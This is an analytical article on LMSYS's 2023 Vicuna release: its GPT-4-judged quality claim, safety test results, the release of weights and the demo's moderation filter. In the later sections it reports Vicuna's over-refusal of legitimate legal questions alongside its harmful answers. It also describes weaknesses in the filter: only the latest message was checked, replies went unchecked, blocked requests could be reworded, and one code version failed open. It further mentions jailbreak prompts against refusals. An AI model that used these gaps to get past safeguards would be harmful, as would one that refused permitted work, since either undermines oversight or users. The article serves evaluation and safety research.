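# LMSYS's Vicuna Release Post of March 2023: Its Limitations, Demo Filter and Terms

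## What did LMSYS release, and what did "90% of ChatGPT's quality" mean?

LMSYS (Large Model Systems Organization) announced the chatbot Vicuna-13B in a blog post on 30 March 2023. The group consisted of nine students and three advisers from UC Berkeley, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It later became better known for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The post, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), explained how the group had built the model and reported a first evaluation. It was also the main place where LMSYS wrote about the model's safety, in one paragraph on limitations and a short licence section.

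The post's full title was "Vicuna: An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was then four months old, and OpenAI had published little about how it worked. GPT-4, the company's strongest model, had been out for about two weeks. LMSYS used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna's answers, and the 90% figure comes from those grades.

### From LLaMA to Vicuna

Vicuna started from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers in February 2023 under a non-commercial licence. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to continue text, not to hold a conversation. Meta had open-sourced the code, but by 18 March the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) had not spread widely, "legitimately, at least", according to the model-hosting company Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023).

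Researchers at Stanford had already turned LLaMA into an assistant cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For their model, Alpaca, they generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for about $500 and spent another $100 on training. LMSYS reused Alpaca's training code but replaced the data with conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people published their chats with ChatGPT. These were longer and had more back-and-forth than Alpaca's examples. LMSYS's follow-up paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), reports that a later and larger ShareGPT collection averaged 2.9 turns per conversation and 373 tokens per response, against 1.0 and 65 for Alpaca.

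To train Vicuna, LMSYS collected about 70,000 conversations through ShareGPT's public interface and converted them from HTML to markdown, a plain-text format. It then removed "some inappropriate or low-quality samples", but did not say how it chose them or how many it removed. It split long conversations to fit the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, which LMSYS had raised from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. During training, it computed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the chatbot's turns, so the model learned to write ChatGPT's side of a conversation and not the user's. An early copy of LMSYS's code repository, *FastChat*, lists three passes through the data.

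This fine-tuning took one day on eight A100 graphics processors. LMSYS cut the bill for the 13B model from around $1,000 to $300 by renting spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at any moment. That price excludes the training of the underlying model, LLaMA-13B, which the post's comparison table lists at 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times the 192 used for fine-tuning. The training examples cost nothing because ShareGPT's users had already produced them, as *Vicuna*, an article in the trade publication The Decoder, pointed out when comparing the bill with Alpaca's.

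According to its version table, LMSYS corrected the model's loss computation after the post, in version 1.1 on 12 April 2023, "for better model quality". So the Vicuna that GPT-4 graded for the post was an early model with a known training fault. The follow-up paper used a later model, trained on 125,000 conversations.

### What became public, and when

The current version of the post offers "the code and weights, along with an online demo" for non-commercial use. LMSYS did not release the conversations it used as training data. In an early version of the repository, it wrote that it might not release them "at the moment" because of "some concerns", which it did not specify. In the post, LMSYS says it has "no plan" to release them, and in a later version of the repository, quoted by the European Open Source AI Index, it rules out doing so.

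The first announcement did not include the weights. GPT-3 Demo's *Vicuna*, an undated directory entry, preserves an older opening that offers "the training and serving code, along with an online demo" but no weights. A blogger's paraphrase of 5 April 2023, gpt4chatgpt's *Vicuna* (2023), has the same opening but later adds that the weights "will also be released" and points to instructions. According to the early copy of the repository, LMSYS planned to publish delta weights, the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, and was "still figuring out a proper way to do so".

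A discussion among people running LLaMA on their own computers helps date the release of the weights. According to the opening message, the weights were still unreleased. In a reply from about 4 April in *Anyone keeping tabs on Vicuna, a new LLaMA-based model?*, Johnson (2023) reported that a converted copy had gone up the day before. LMSYS's version table gives 30 March for the first weights, which does not fit the other evidence. Most likely, the table uses the date of the announcement, and the files followed within about four days.

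LMSYS then rewrote the opening and the release section without marking the change. The only revision it labelled "Edited" is a link to the follow-up paper on GPT-4 as a judge. People who read the post now are likely to assume that the weights came out together with the text on safety. On 30 March, outsiders could use Vicuna only through the demo, which LMSYS controlled, but less than a week later people were running it at home.

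### How GPT-4 arrived at 92%

LMSYS evaluated Vicuna on eight categories of question, including roleplay, Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities), and coding and mathematics. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and LMSYS picked ten per category, 80 in all. It collected answers from Vicuna, LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. GPT-4 was then shown each question with Vicuna's answer and one competitor's, and gave each answer a score out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LMSYS added up each model's 80 scores in each pairing. The last column below is one total divided by the other.

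| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

"90% of ChatGPT's quality" means that Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693. The asterisk in the title led to a note in which LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous work. Further down, LMSYS repeated that the method was not yet rigorous and added that GPT-4 was "not very good" at judging coding and mathematics. These warnings are fair, but the number sometimes appeared without them. LMSYS itself dropped the asterisk in the early repository. *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, a press release from partner university MBZUAI, also gave the 90% without the asterisk, though it did call the quality "subjective".

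Vicuna answered the 80 questions only once, but the table gives it a total of 704 next to Alpaca and 638 next to ChatGPT, a difference that the asterisk does not explain. GPT-4 scored the same answers higher when they were paired with weak ones and lower when they were paired with strong ones. The difference is 66 points, or 0.8 points per question, which is more than the 55 points that separate Vicuna from ChatGPT. Totals can therefore be compared only within a pairing, since setting Vicuna's 704 against ChatGPT's 693 would make Vicuna look like the better model.

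A percentage of points is a poor guide to how often one model beats another. Alpaca's total was 83% of Vicuna's when the two were compared, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Most scores are in the upper part of the scale, so a model can lose nearly every comparison and still earn most of its opponent's total. The post also reports that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, which means it rated Vicuna's answer worse on 55%.

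### How good a judge was GPT-4?

LMSYS did not state in the post which answer GPT-4 saw first, and the order strongly affected the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, reran the 80 questions with LMSYS's scoring prompt and then swapped the order of the answers. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The verdict changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Vicuna beat Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions in either position. The claim that Vicuna was better than Alpaca is therefore solid, but the method was weakest for the comparison with ChatGPT, which is the one in the post's title.

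Three of the researchers also judged the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers. GPT-4, used as in the post, matched their majority verdict 52.7% of the time. The individual annotators matched it 71.7% of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. GPT-4's agreement rose to 62.5% when it had to write its explanation before scoring and the researchers averaged several runs over both orders of the answers.

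Zheng and colleagues reached a more favourable result a few months after the release. They wrote MT-bench, a new set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the main evidence for "LLM-as-a-judge", the practice of letting one language model grade another, and it is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a human voter on average. But the average includes easy cases, and agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one model was much stronger.

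The paper also measured how the judge went wrong:

- **Position.** Given two similar answers, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time with the paper's standard prompt. With a prompt asking for two scores, as the post's did, consistency fell to 51.2%, and nearly all the inconsistent verdicts went to whichever answer came first. The test was a hard one, since both answers came from the same model.
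- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, and two rival judges did so in 91.3%.
- **Its own style.** GPT-4's own answers won about 10% more often under its own judgment than under human votes. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too thin to call this a bias. It would matter for Vicuna, which learned from the output of OpenAI's models.
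- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution to compare against, it did so in 3.

MT-bench also provides a second estimate to compare with the 90% figure. Here GPT-4 graded each answer alone, so a competing answer couldn't affect the score. Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39 out of 10, which is 80% of the 7.94 averaged by GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. However, the questions were different, and this version of Vicuna had been trained on more data. The gap depended heavily on the subject. In comparisons among the paper's models, Vicuna won 47.5% of the time in the humanities and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%, but in mathematics Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

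One experiment in the paper bears on what such a grade measures. Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on only 3,000 selected conversations. It scored 5.95 on MT-bench, almost the same as the version trained on the full collection (6.00). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 37.3%, compared with 47.1% for the full version and 35.2% for LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning. A few thousand conversations were enough to teach the style that GPT-4 grades highly, but they added very little knowledge.

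Human votes supported the more modest part of the post's claim. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which LMSYS published in May, put Vicuna-13B first on its initial leaderboard with an Elo rating of 1169, compared with 1008 for Alpaca-13B. That gap corresponds to winning about 72% of the time, a clear lead but well short of 90%. LMSYS soon moved on from the post's evaluation, recommending MT-bench in a later version of the repository and referring to the "old 80 questions".

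Later research makes the 85% look less impressive. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, and used Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-bench scored about 0.48. Much of the drop seems to come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement where random voting would give 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49. Their human voters did no better (63%, or about 0.45), so part of the disagreement comes from the questions, many of which are matters of taste.

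When a model scores answers one at a time, its scores can conflict with the choices it makes when comparing the same answers directly. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), this happened in 23% of cases with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and some of the preferences were circular. Using a finer scale and averaging over all the scores the judge might have given reduced the conflicts to 15%.

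Judges have improved most at judging correctness. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which two members of the Vicuna team co-wrote, contains 350 pairs of answers in which one is right and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, did barely better than guessing. In the 2026 tests, which used a different counting rule, GPT-4o picked the right answer 67% of the time and the best judges about 96%. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 models. The order of the answers barely affected some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but still noticeably affected others, including GPT-5.4.

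The 92% did not measure safety, and a better judge would not have changed that, because harmlessness was not one of the four qualities GPT-4 scored. A chatbot could have earned full marks for a detailed and accurate answer to a dangerous request. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their follow-up also "largely neglects safety".

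## What limitations did the post admit, and how safe was the model?

GPT-4 did not grade Vicuna for safety, so the post's only information about safety was in its limitations paragraph. There, LMSYS warned that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics, might misidentify itself, and could make factual errors, and that not enough work had been done on safety, toxicity and bias. LMSYS also mentioned the demo's filter and said it hoped Vicuna would be "an open starting point for future research to tackle these limitations".

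### The admitted weaknesses

LMSYS was firmest about reasoning and mathematics, writing that Vicuna "is not good at" such tasks. The mathematics results in its follow-up paper supported this. The limitations paragraph doesn't mention coding, which LMSYS described earlier in the post as a weakness of "these chatbots" in general, including ChatGPT and Bard.

LMSYS also warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately. It gave no example, but the likely cause is the training data, since ChatGPT sometimes introduces itself as a product of OpenAI. LMSYS seems to have tried to correct this with scripted examples. In *dummy conversation*, a third-party copy of sample training data, a user asks the chatbot who it is, and the reply begins "You can call me Vicuna".

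About Vicuna's factual accuracy, LMSYS wrote only that the model "may have limitations". Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that training a model to imitate ChatGPT can make it less accurate. The UC Berkeley researchers trained LLaMA and other models on about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations and some smaller collections. In its post, LMSYS had thanked three of the eight researchers for their advice. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 20% before the training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

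The same training made the answers sound more reliable. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's outputs to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% for the model trained on the most ChatGPT text. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that people without expertise or much time were missing the errors. Vicuna may have lost less knowledge than these Berkeley models. LMSYS's 7B version later beat plain LLaMA on MMLU, while the Berkeley models did not improve on any benchmark. But the post did not tell readers that a confident tone was part of the problem.

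LMSYS wrote in the post that Vicuna "has not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety or mitigate potential toxicity or bias". The only safety-related step in the recipe was the removal of some "inappropriate" conversations, although the wording suggests that LMSYS had done some safety training and considered it insufficient. LMSYS researchers were more direct later that year, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) put Vicuna among the "open models without safety-related training" in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*.

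In the post, LMSYS reported no safety tests and no figures for toxicity or bias, although researchers had published test sets for both. It named no likely misuses, such as fraud or harassment, and gave no advice to people who might run the model themselves. Readers could not tell from the paragraph alone how often Vicuna answered harmful requests.

The Decoder reported the model's weaknesses in reasoning, mathematics and facts, and described the demo's filter, but left out the post's brief warning about the lack of safety optimisation. LMSYS's later *Vicuna Model Card*, the short description that accompanies version 1.5, lists researchers and hobbyists as the intended users but has no section on limitations or safety.

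### Why Vicuna refused anything at all

Vicuna learned from ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic output and refuse questionable requests, and some of its refusals were in the conversations that people published on ShareGPT. Fine-tuning on these conversations made Vicuna more likely to refuse in similar situations and to use lists, as ChatGPT often did.

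Gudibande and colleagues measured this effect in their own models. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce toxic text, and scored the results with Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. The more ChatGPT text a model had trained on, the less toxic its output became. Imitation transferred OpenAI's safety behavior much better than ChatGPT's knowledge.

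A comparison with Alpaca supports the same explanation. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested several chatbots on 140 provocative prompts from 14 categories of harm, with answers judged by people, GPT-4 and a specially trained classifier. Vicuna-7B was about as safe as GPT-3.5, while both sizes of Alpaca did worse. Alpaca and Vicuna had the same base model, and neither had safety training of its own. The main difference was that only Vicuna had learned from real conversations with ChatGPT.

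The refusals Vicuna learned from ChatGPT had gaps that LMSYS did not choose and could not easily see. In *Open-source Language Models*, a report based partly on an interview with a member of LMSYS, Huang (2023) pointed out that ShareGPT's users had already selected the data by sharing conversations they found interesting. That selection also determined which refusals were in Vicuna's training data. LMSYS may have widened the gaps when it removed inappropriate conversations, because conversations in which ChatGPT refused an inappropriate request contained that request and could have been removed too.

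According to LMSYS's documentation, each conversation opened with an instruction describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". LMSYS did not mention harm in the instruction or ask the model to be careful.

### Ordinary harmful requests

Two tests from 2023 show how well Vicuna's inherited refusals worked when people asked for something harmful in plain words. The first, *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), collected 939 questions that a responsible chatbot should not simply answer. Three annotators read six chatbots' answers and agreed on which were harmful. Vicuna-7B, version 1.3, gave 52 harmful answers (5.5%), compared with 23 from GPT-4, 16 from Claude and 14 from ChatGPT. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which had gone through safety training, gave the fewest, with 3, and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 gave the most, with 85.

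Vicuna handled nearly 95% of the questions acceptably, but it gave almost four times as many harmful answers as ChatGPT, the model it imitated. This is compatible with the near-tie in *BeaverTails*, because at these rates 140 prompts would produce about eight harmful answers from Vicuna and two from ChatGPT, a difference that is easy to miss in such a small test.

About half of Vicuna's harmful answers involved private information about people or sensitive information about organisations. Vicuna tended to dispute a question or say it lacked the information, while the commercial models more often refused outright. Some answers from Vicuna and ChatGLM2 began by declining or criticising the request but then gave harmful advice, as one would expect from models that had learned the wording of refusals better than when to refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the test contains no harmless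 questions, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), the second and shorter test, used 100 prompts on subjects such as suicide, child abuse and fraud, and trained annotators labelled the responses. Vicuna-13B responded unsafely to 24% of the prompts. Llama-2-13B and Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe responses and GPT-4 gave one. Several open models did worse than Vicuna, including Mistral-7B at 49% and Dolly at 69%.

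| Subject of the prompts | Unsafe responses from Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 40% |
| Physical harm | 30% |
| Illegal items | 20% |
| Child abuse | 15% |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 15% |

Each row is based on only 20 prompts, so the order of the subjects is rough. The overall rate is much higher than in *Do-Not-Answer* partly because every prompt here concerned a severe harm, whereas the earlier set included mild cases such as users who treat the chatbot as a friend. The researchers also noticed that Vicuna often continued the user's prompt instead of answering it, possibly because the test's format differed from the one LMSYS had trained the model on.

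Vidgen and colleagues then repeated the test with an opening instruction to avoid harmful content. Across all 15 models, unsafe responses fell from 25% to 16%. Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, and LMSYS could have recommended one to people who downloaded the weights.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper introducing that model, human raters had already found more safety violations from Vicuna and another open model, MPT, than from Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT or Falcon. Meta was comparing its own product with competitors, but the independent tests also ranked Llama 2 as safer than Vicuna.

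### A million conversations on LMSYS's own site

The largest body of evidence comes from LMSYS itself. Zheng and colleagues published one million conversations that people had with 25 models on the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena between April and August 2023. The users came from about 210,000 IP addresses, and almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B. The researchers ran every message through OpenAI's moderation API, which flags text that scores above a threshold in categories such as sexual, hateful or violent content. About 5% of the conversations contained at least one flagged message.

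For seven of the models, they counted the conversations in which a user's message was flagged and those in which a reply was flagged. In a smaller test, they gave every model the same 50 jailbreak conversations, which were written to get around a chatbot's refusals. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second, as a percentage.

| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged reply | Ratio | Flagged replies in the 50 fixed conversations |
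|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95% | not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% | 66% (version 1.5) |
| Alpaca-13B | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 | 94 | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 30% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 18 | 23% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 53 | 6% | 16% |

The gap between 85% for Vicuna-13B and 6% for Llama-2-13B-chat overstates the difference between the models, because people chose which model to talk to and asked different models for different things. A flagged user message appeared in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 3% for Vicuna-13B. Users looking for forbidden content had apparently found that Vicuna-33B would supply it and kept returning to it. The counts also include duplicates, so one person who tried the same prompt fifty times could be counted fifty times. Most users were hobbyists and researchers,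 who are more likely than the general public to test a model's limits.

The ratio may also overstate the success rate, because LMSYS's definition counted any conversation with a flagged reply, even if none of the user's messages were flagged. If some of the 13,463 conversations had a flagged reply but no flagged user message, fewer than 85% of the flagged requests succeeded.

Of Vicuna-13B's 13,463 conversations with a flagged reply, 10,941 (81%) were flagged for sexual content, 12% for violence and about 1% for self-harm. (One conversation can fall into several categories.) A flag marks a kind of content and does not prove harm, so an erotic story between adults counts the same as instructions for hurting someone. The moderation API also misses a good deal of harmful text, so the true numbers could be higher. The 85% mainly reflects Vicuna writing sexual content when users asked for it.

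The 50 fixed conversations give a fairer comparison because every model received the same prompts. The gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-13B-chat was smaller but still large, with Vicuna at 66% and Llama-2-13B-chat at 16%. Alpaca did worse than Vicuna, reversing their order in the real conversations, though by only four conversations out of 50. The researchers had chosen the prompts from the top attempts against ten models, so the rates show how the models handled adversarial prompts rather than everyday use.

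This test is especially informative for Vicuna 1.5, which LMSYS released in August 2023, because it was built on Llama 2, the same base model as Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat. Meta gave its chatbot dedicated safety training, while LMSYS again fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. The two models differ in other ways too, but the fourfold gap between them is strong evidence that inherited refusals were a poor substitute for safety training. Those refusals held up fairly well against plain questions but failed when users tried to get around them.

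Neither set of figures describes the exact model in the post. LMSYS soon replaced that version, so most of the Vicuna-13B conversations were probably with a later one.

### Was it right to release the weights?

Critics of open release argue that once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor it, withdraw it or stop them from removing its guardrails. Few people seem to have made this argument about Vicuna by name. Huang came closest, in an August 2023 report that described the risks of open models and used Vicuna as a case study. One example was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make deepfakes after its open release. But Huang explicitly declined to weigh the benefits against the risks, and did not call LMSYS irresponsible.

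LMSYS had written that Vicuna's safety was not assured, and the one safeguard it described protected only the demo, yet it released the weights within days. Any later improvement would reach only people who chose to install it. People also still download old versions. In mid-2026, the model-hosting site Hugging Face listed 77,794 downloads in a month for the 7B model of version 1.5.

Vicuna may have made misuse easier, even though LLaMA had leaked a week after Meta released it and anyone with bad intentions could already get a model with no refusals. Plain LLaMA often failed to follow instructions, and fine-tuning on ChatGPT's conversations fixed that. The training gave a would-be criminal little new knowledge, but some crimes, such as scams, need fluent text more than knowledge. Scams were also Vicuna's worst subject in *SimpleSafetyTests*.

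LMSYS's own defence came in the last sentence of the limitations paragraph, which presented Vicuna as an "open starting point". The argument was that researchers need open models to study and repair such faults. Huang gave two reasons this might be true. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, and people will find a model's flaws sooner if many of them test it.

Later events partly proved LMSYS right. Within a month, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had released a version of Vicuna further trained on human feedback, a step LMSYS had skipped. LMSYS later fine-tuned Vicuna-7B to recognise harmful messages, and it roughly matched GPT-4 on 110 difficult examples. Vicuna's weaker safeguards made it more useful for this kind of safety research than Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored almost zero on the same task because it refused to assess nearly all of the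 messages.

The case for releasing the weights has limits, though, and is strongest for work that changes the model or looks inside it. The two tests with plain harmful requests needed only the models' answers, and Vidgen and colleagues got Vicuna's through a hosting company without running the weights themselves. A demo with access for researchers could have served the same purpose. LMSYS also withheld the training conversations, which outsiders would have needed to find out which refusals Vicuna had learned. And as Gudibande and colleagues pointed out, some scientific questions are hard to answer with an imitation of ChatGPT because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the original was made.

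A third group objected to the refusals themselves. In *Uncensored*, a Hugging Face discussion from soon after the release, one user had assumed that only the demo restricted what Vicuna would write and was surprised to learn that the training data did too. Several complained of political bias or argued that adults could judge for themselves what was good or bad. One, who wanted help with fiction, said ChatGPT had treated a harmless request for romance novels as inappropriate. Others replied that OpenAI was trying to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, or that the restrictions existed for less careful users. Some people also tried to remove or get around Vicuna's refusals.

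Some evidence suggests that Vicuna often refused the wrong questions. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of questions about safety and the law, Vicuna-7B v1.5 refused 721 questions, more than any other model, yet the two Vicuna models had the lowest scores in every category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused often but remained highly accurate, so frequent refusals don't necessarily go with poor answers. Critics could therefore complain, with some justification, that Vicuna refused both too much and too little. OpenAI had decided what ChatGPT should refuse, and ShareGPT's users had decided which of those refusals to publish. LMSYS had set no policy of its own for judging whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

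## What did the demo's moderation filter do, and how much did it catch?

Vicuna had learned its refusals from ChatGPT. The only safeguard LMSYS described adding itself was the OpenAI moderation API, which its post said it used "to filter out inappropriate user inputs in our online demo". Zheng and colleagues list five kinds of content that the API flags: sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. None covers fraud, the area where Vicuna did worst in *SimpleSafetyTests*.

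### One message's path through the server

An undated copy of LMSYS's server code on Hugging Face shows how the filter worked. The copy is later than the post, so some details may have been different at launch. When a user presses Send, the server first passes the message to a moderation function, which can send the text to OpenAI and returns yes or no. If it returns no, the server adds the message to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model.

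If the answer is yes, the server logs the message and the user's IP address, then replaces the message with a notice. In another copy on Hugging Face, the notice reads "YOUR INPUT VIOLATES OUR CONTENT MODERATION GUIDELINES." The model receives the notice instead of the user's words and answers it as if the user had typed it. The conversation continues, so the user can immediately reword the request and try again.

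The function checks only the newest message, so a follow-up that looks harmless on its own can pass even if it asks the model to build on something from earlier in the conversation.

The server does not check replies. It displays the model's answer as the model generates it and then saves it to a log. Users have a "Flag" button for bad replies, but pressing it only adds an entry to the log. The Decoder wrongly reported in its article on the release that the API filtered out inappropriate output.

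The filter also depended on OpenAI's service being available. In a copy of the code from about mid-2023, also on Hugging Face, the function treats a message as clean if the call to OpenAI fails, and it does not record the failure. During an outage, every message would have gone to Vicuna unchecked. In later copies, the function tries the call three times and treats the message as flagged if every try fails.

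People who downloaded Vicuna got no filter with the weights. LMSYS's FastChat software includes a moderation setting that is off by default. A July 2024 log on Hugging Face shows someone running Vicuna-7B on their own computer with the setting off.

### How accurate was the API on the demo's own traffic?

The best evidence comes from *ToxicChat*, for which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 queries that people typed into the Vicuna demo in its first two weeks, from 30 March to 12 April 2023, and tested the API on part of them. The seven researchers were at UC San Diego, and the first author, Zi Lin, was also a member of the Vicuna team. They used only the first message of each conversation, and nearly all were in English.

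Four of the researchers labelled the queries as toxic or not. To save work, they first ran most of the queries through Google's Perspective detector and accepted those with very low scores as harmless. In a trial, this shortcut missed one toxic query out of 48. They labelled the other 5,634 queries by hand, with two annotators reading each one and discussing any disagreement, and used GPT-4 to help look for toxic queries they had overlooked. They found that 7.18% of the full set was toxic, though the paper gives 7.10%. About a quarter of the toxic queries were jailbreaks.

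The researchers then tested several detectors on half the data. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic queries that a detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
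| Small model trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Out of 1,000 such queries, the annotators would consider about 72 toxic. The API flags about 10, of which 8 are toxic and 2 are harmless, so it misses about 64 toxic queries, or almost nine out of ten. Ordinary users would hardly have noticed the filter, since it wrongly stopped only about one harmless query in 500.

Lin and colleagues attribute the misses to the difference between chatbot queries and the social media posts used in most research on toxicity detection. People state their views directly in posts, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions. One query in the set politely asked for an IQ ranking of people by race and contained no offensive words. To test the explanation, the researchers trained the same small model separately on six older datasets. Consistent with the explanation, all six versions did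 worse than the one trained on ToxicChat, and the best of the six was trained on ConvAbuse, a dataset of conversations with chatbots.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The annotators used a broad definition of undesired content from research on offensive language, and they counted jailbreaks as toxic even when the text looked harmless. OpenAI built its API around its own categories, so some of the 64 misses are queries it was never meant to flag. The model trained on ToxicChat also had an advantage because the same annotators labeled its training and test data. LMSYS could not have used such a model in March 2023, because the training data came from the demo. The API was a reasonable choice at launch, and it did better than Perspective, the other ready-made service in the test.

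Lin and colleagues trained a detector on Vicuna's replies alone, and it found 58.7% of the toxic queries, fewer than the detector trained on the queries. Using both together made almost no difference. However, the experiment only tested whether toxic queries could be detected from the replies. A filter on replies could also have stopped harmful text that Vicuna wrote in answer to an innocent-looking query.

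### Had the filter already removed the worst queries?

The API's true recall may be higher than the measured 11.7%. The queries in ToxicChat came with replies from Vicuna, so they had presumably passed the filter already. If the filter had blocked the most obvious cases, ToxicChat tested the API only on queries it had missed the first time.

When the researchers ran the API on these queries, it flagged about 1% of them, or roughly 100 if the tested half is typical of the whole set. But a working filter should have stopped those queries before Vicuna could answer. OpenAI may have changed the API in the meantime, some calls may have failed, or the filter may have been off for part of the two weeks. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy.

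Suppose that for every 1,000 queries Vicuna answered, the missing queries included another X toxic ones that the filter had blocked. Recall would be (8 + X) / (72 + X). To reach 50%, X would have to be 56, so the filter would have had to block nearly as many toxic queries as it let through.

An estimate based on LMSYS's later logs is lower. About 3.2% of the logged conversations with Vicuna-13B contained a user message that the API flagged. If unfiltered traffic had the same rate, X was about 19 and recall was about 30%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 3.2% counts flagged messages anywhere in a conversation, while ToxicChat includes only the first message.

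The missing queries don't affect the finding that about 7% of the queries Vicuna answered in those two weeks were toxic by the annotators' standard.

### A harder test

LMSYS tested the API itself later in 2023, using the million conversations it had logged. Zheng and colleagues found that the API was mostly accurate on highly toxic messages but missed many harmful ones. They picked 110 messages that version 005 of the API had not flagged, labelled them by hand (25 turned out to be non-toxic), and had several models sort them into the five categories. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is low if either is low.

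Version 006 of the API, which OpenAI had introduced on 25 August 2023, scored 0.36, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The researchers had built the test from the previous version's mistakes, so the 0.36 is a poor measure of how the API handled ordinary traffic, and the comparison puts the API at a disadvantage. GPT-4's score still shows that a general-purpose model could already recognise many of the messages the API had missed. Vicuna-7B, with no extra training for the task, scored 0.35, about the same as the API.

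### How long did the filter cover Vicuna?

LMSYS's code and logs suggest that Vicuna did not have the moderation filter for long, although the post gives the impression of a permanent safeguard. In the mid-2023 copy of FastChat, the moderation function takes only the text of a message and does not distinguish between models, so it covered Vicuna if LMSYS had it switched on. The copy's date is inferred from LMSYS's accompanying introduction, whose newest news item is from June 2023.

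The filter was probably not always on between April and August 2023. In the logs from those months, the API flagged a user message in almost 16,000 conversations with Vicuna-13B and in nearly a quarter of those with Vicuna-33B. A working filter would have replaced those messages with the notice.

Some messages may have got through because the live filter used an older version of the API than the one LMSYS later used to tag the logs. A tutorial by the programming site Clay-Atlas (2023) shows that the API was running version 004 in mid-June. Failed API calls could account for some more. But neither explanation easily accounts for a rate of nearly a quarter, so LMSYS most likely left Vicuna unfiltered for at least part of those five months.

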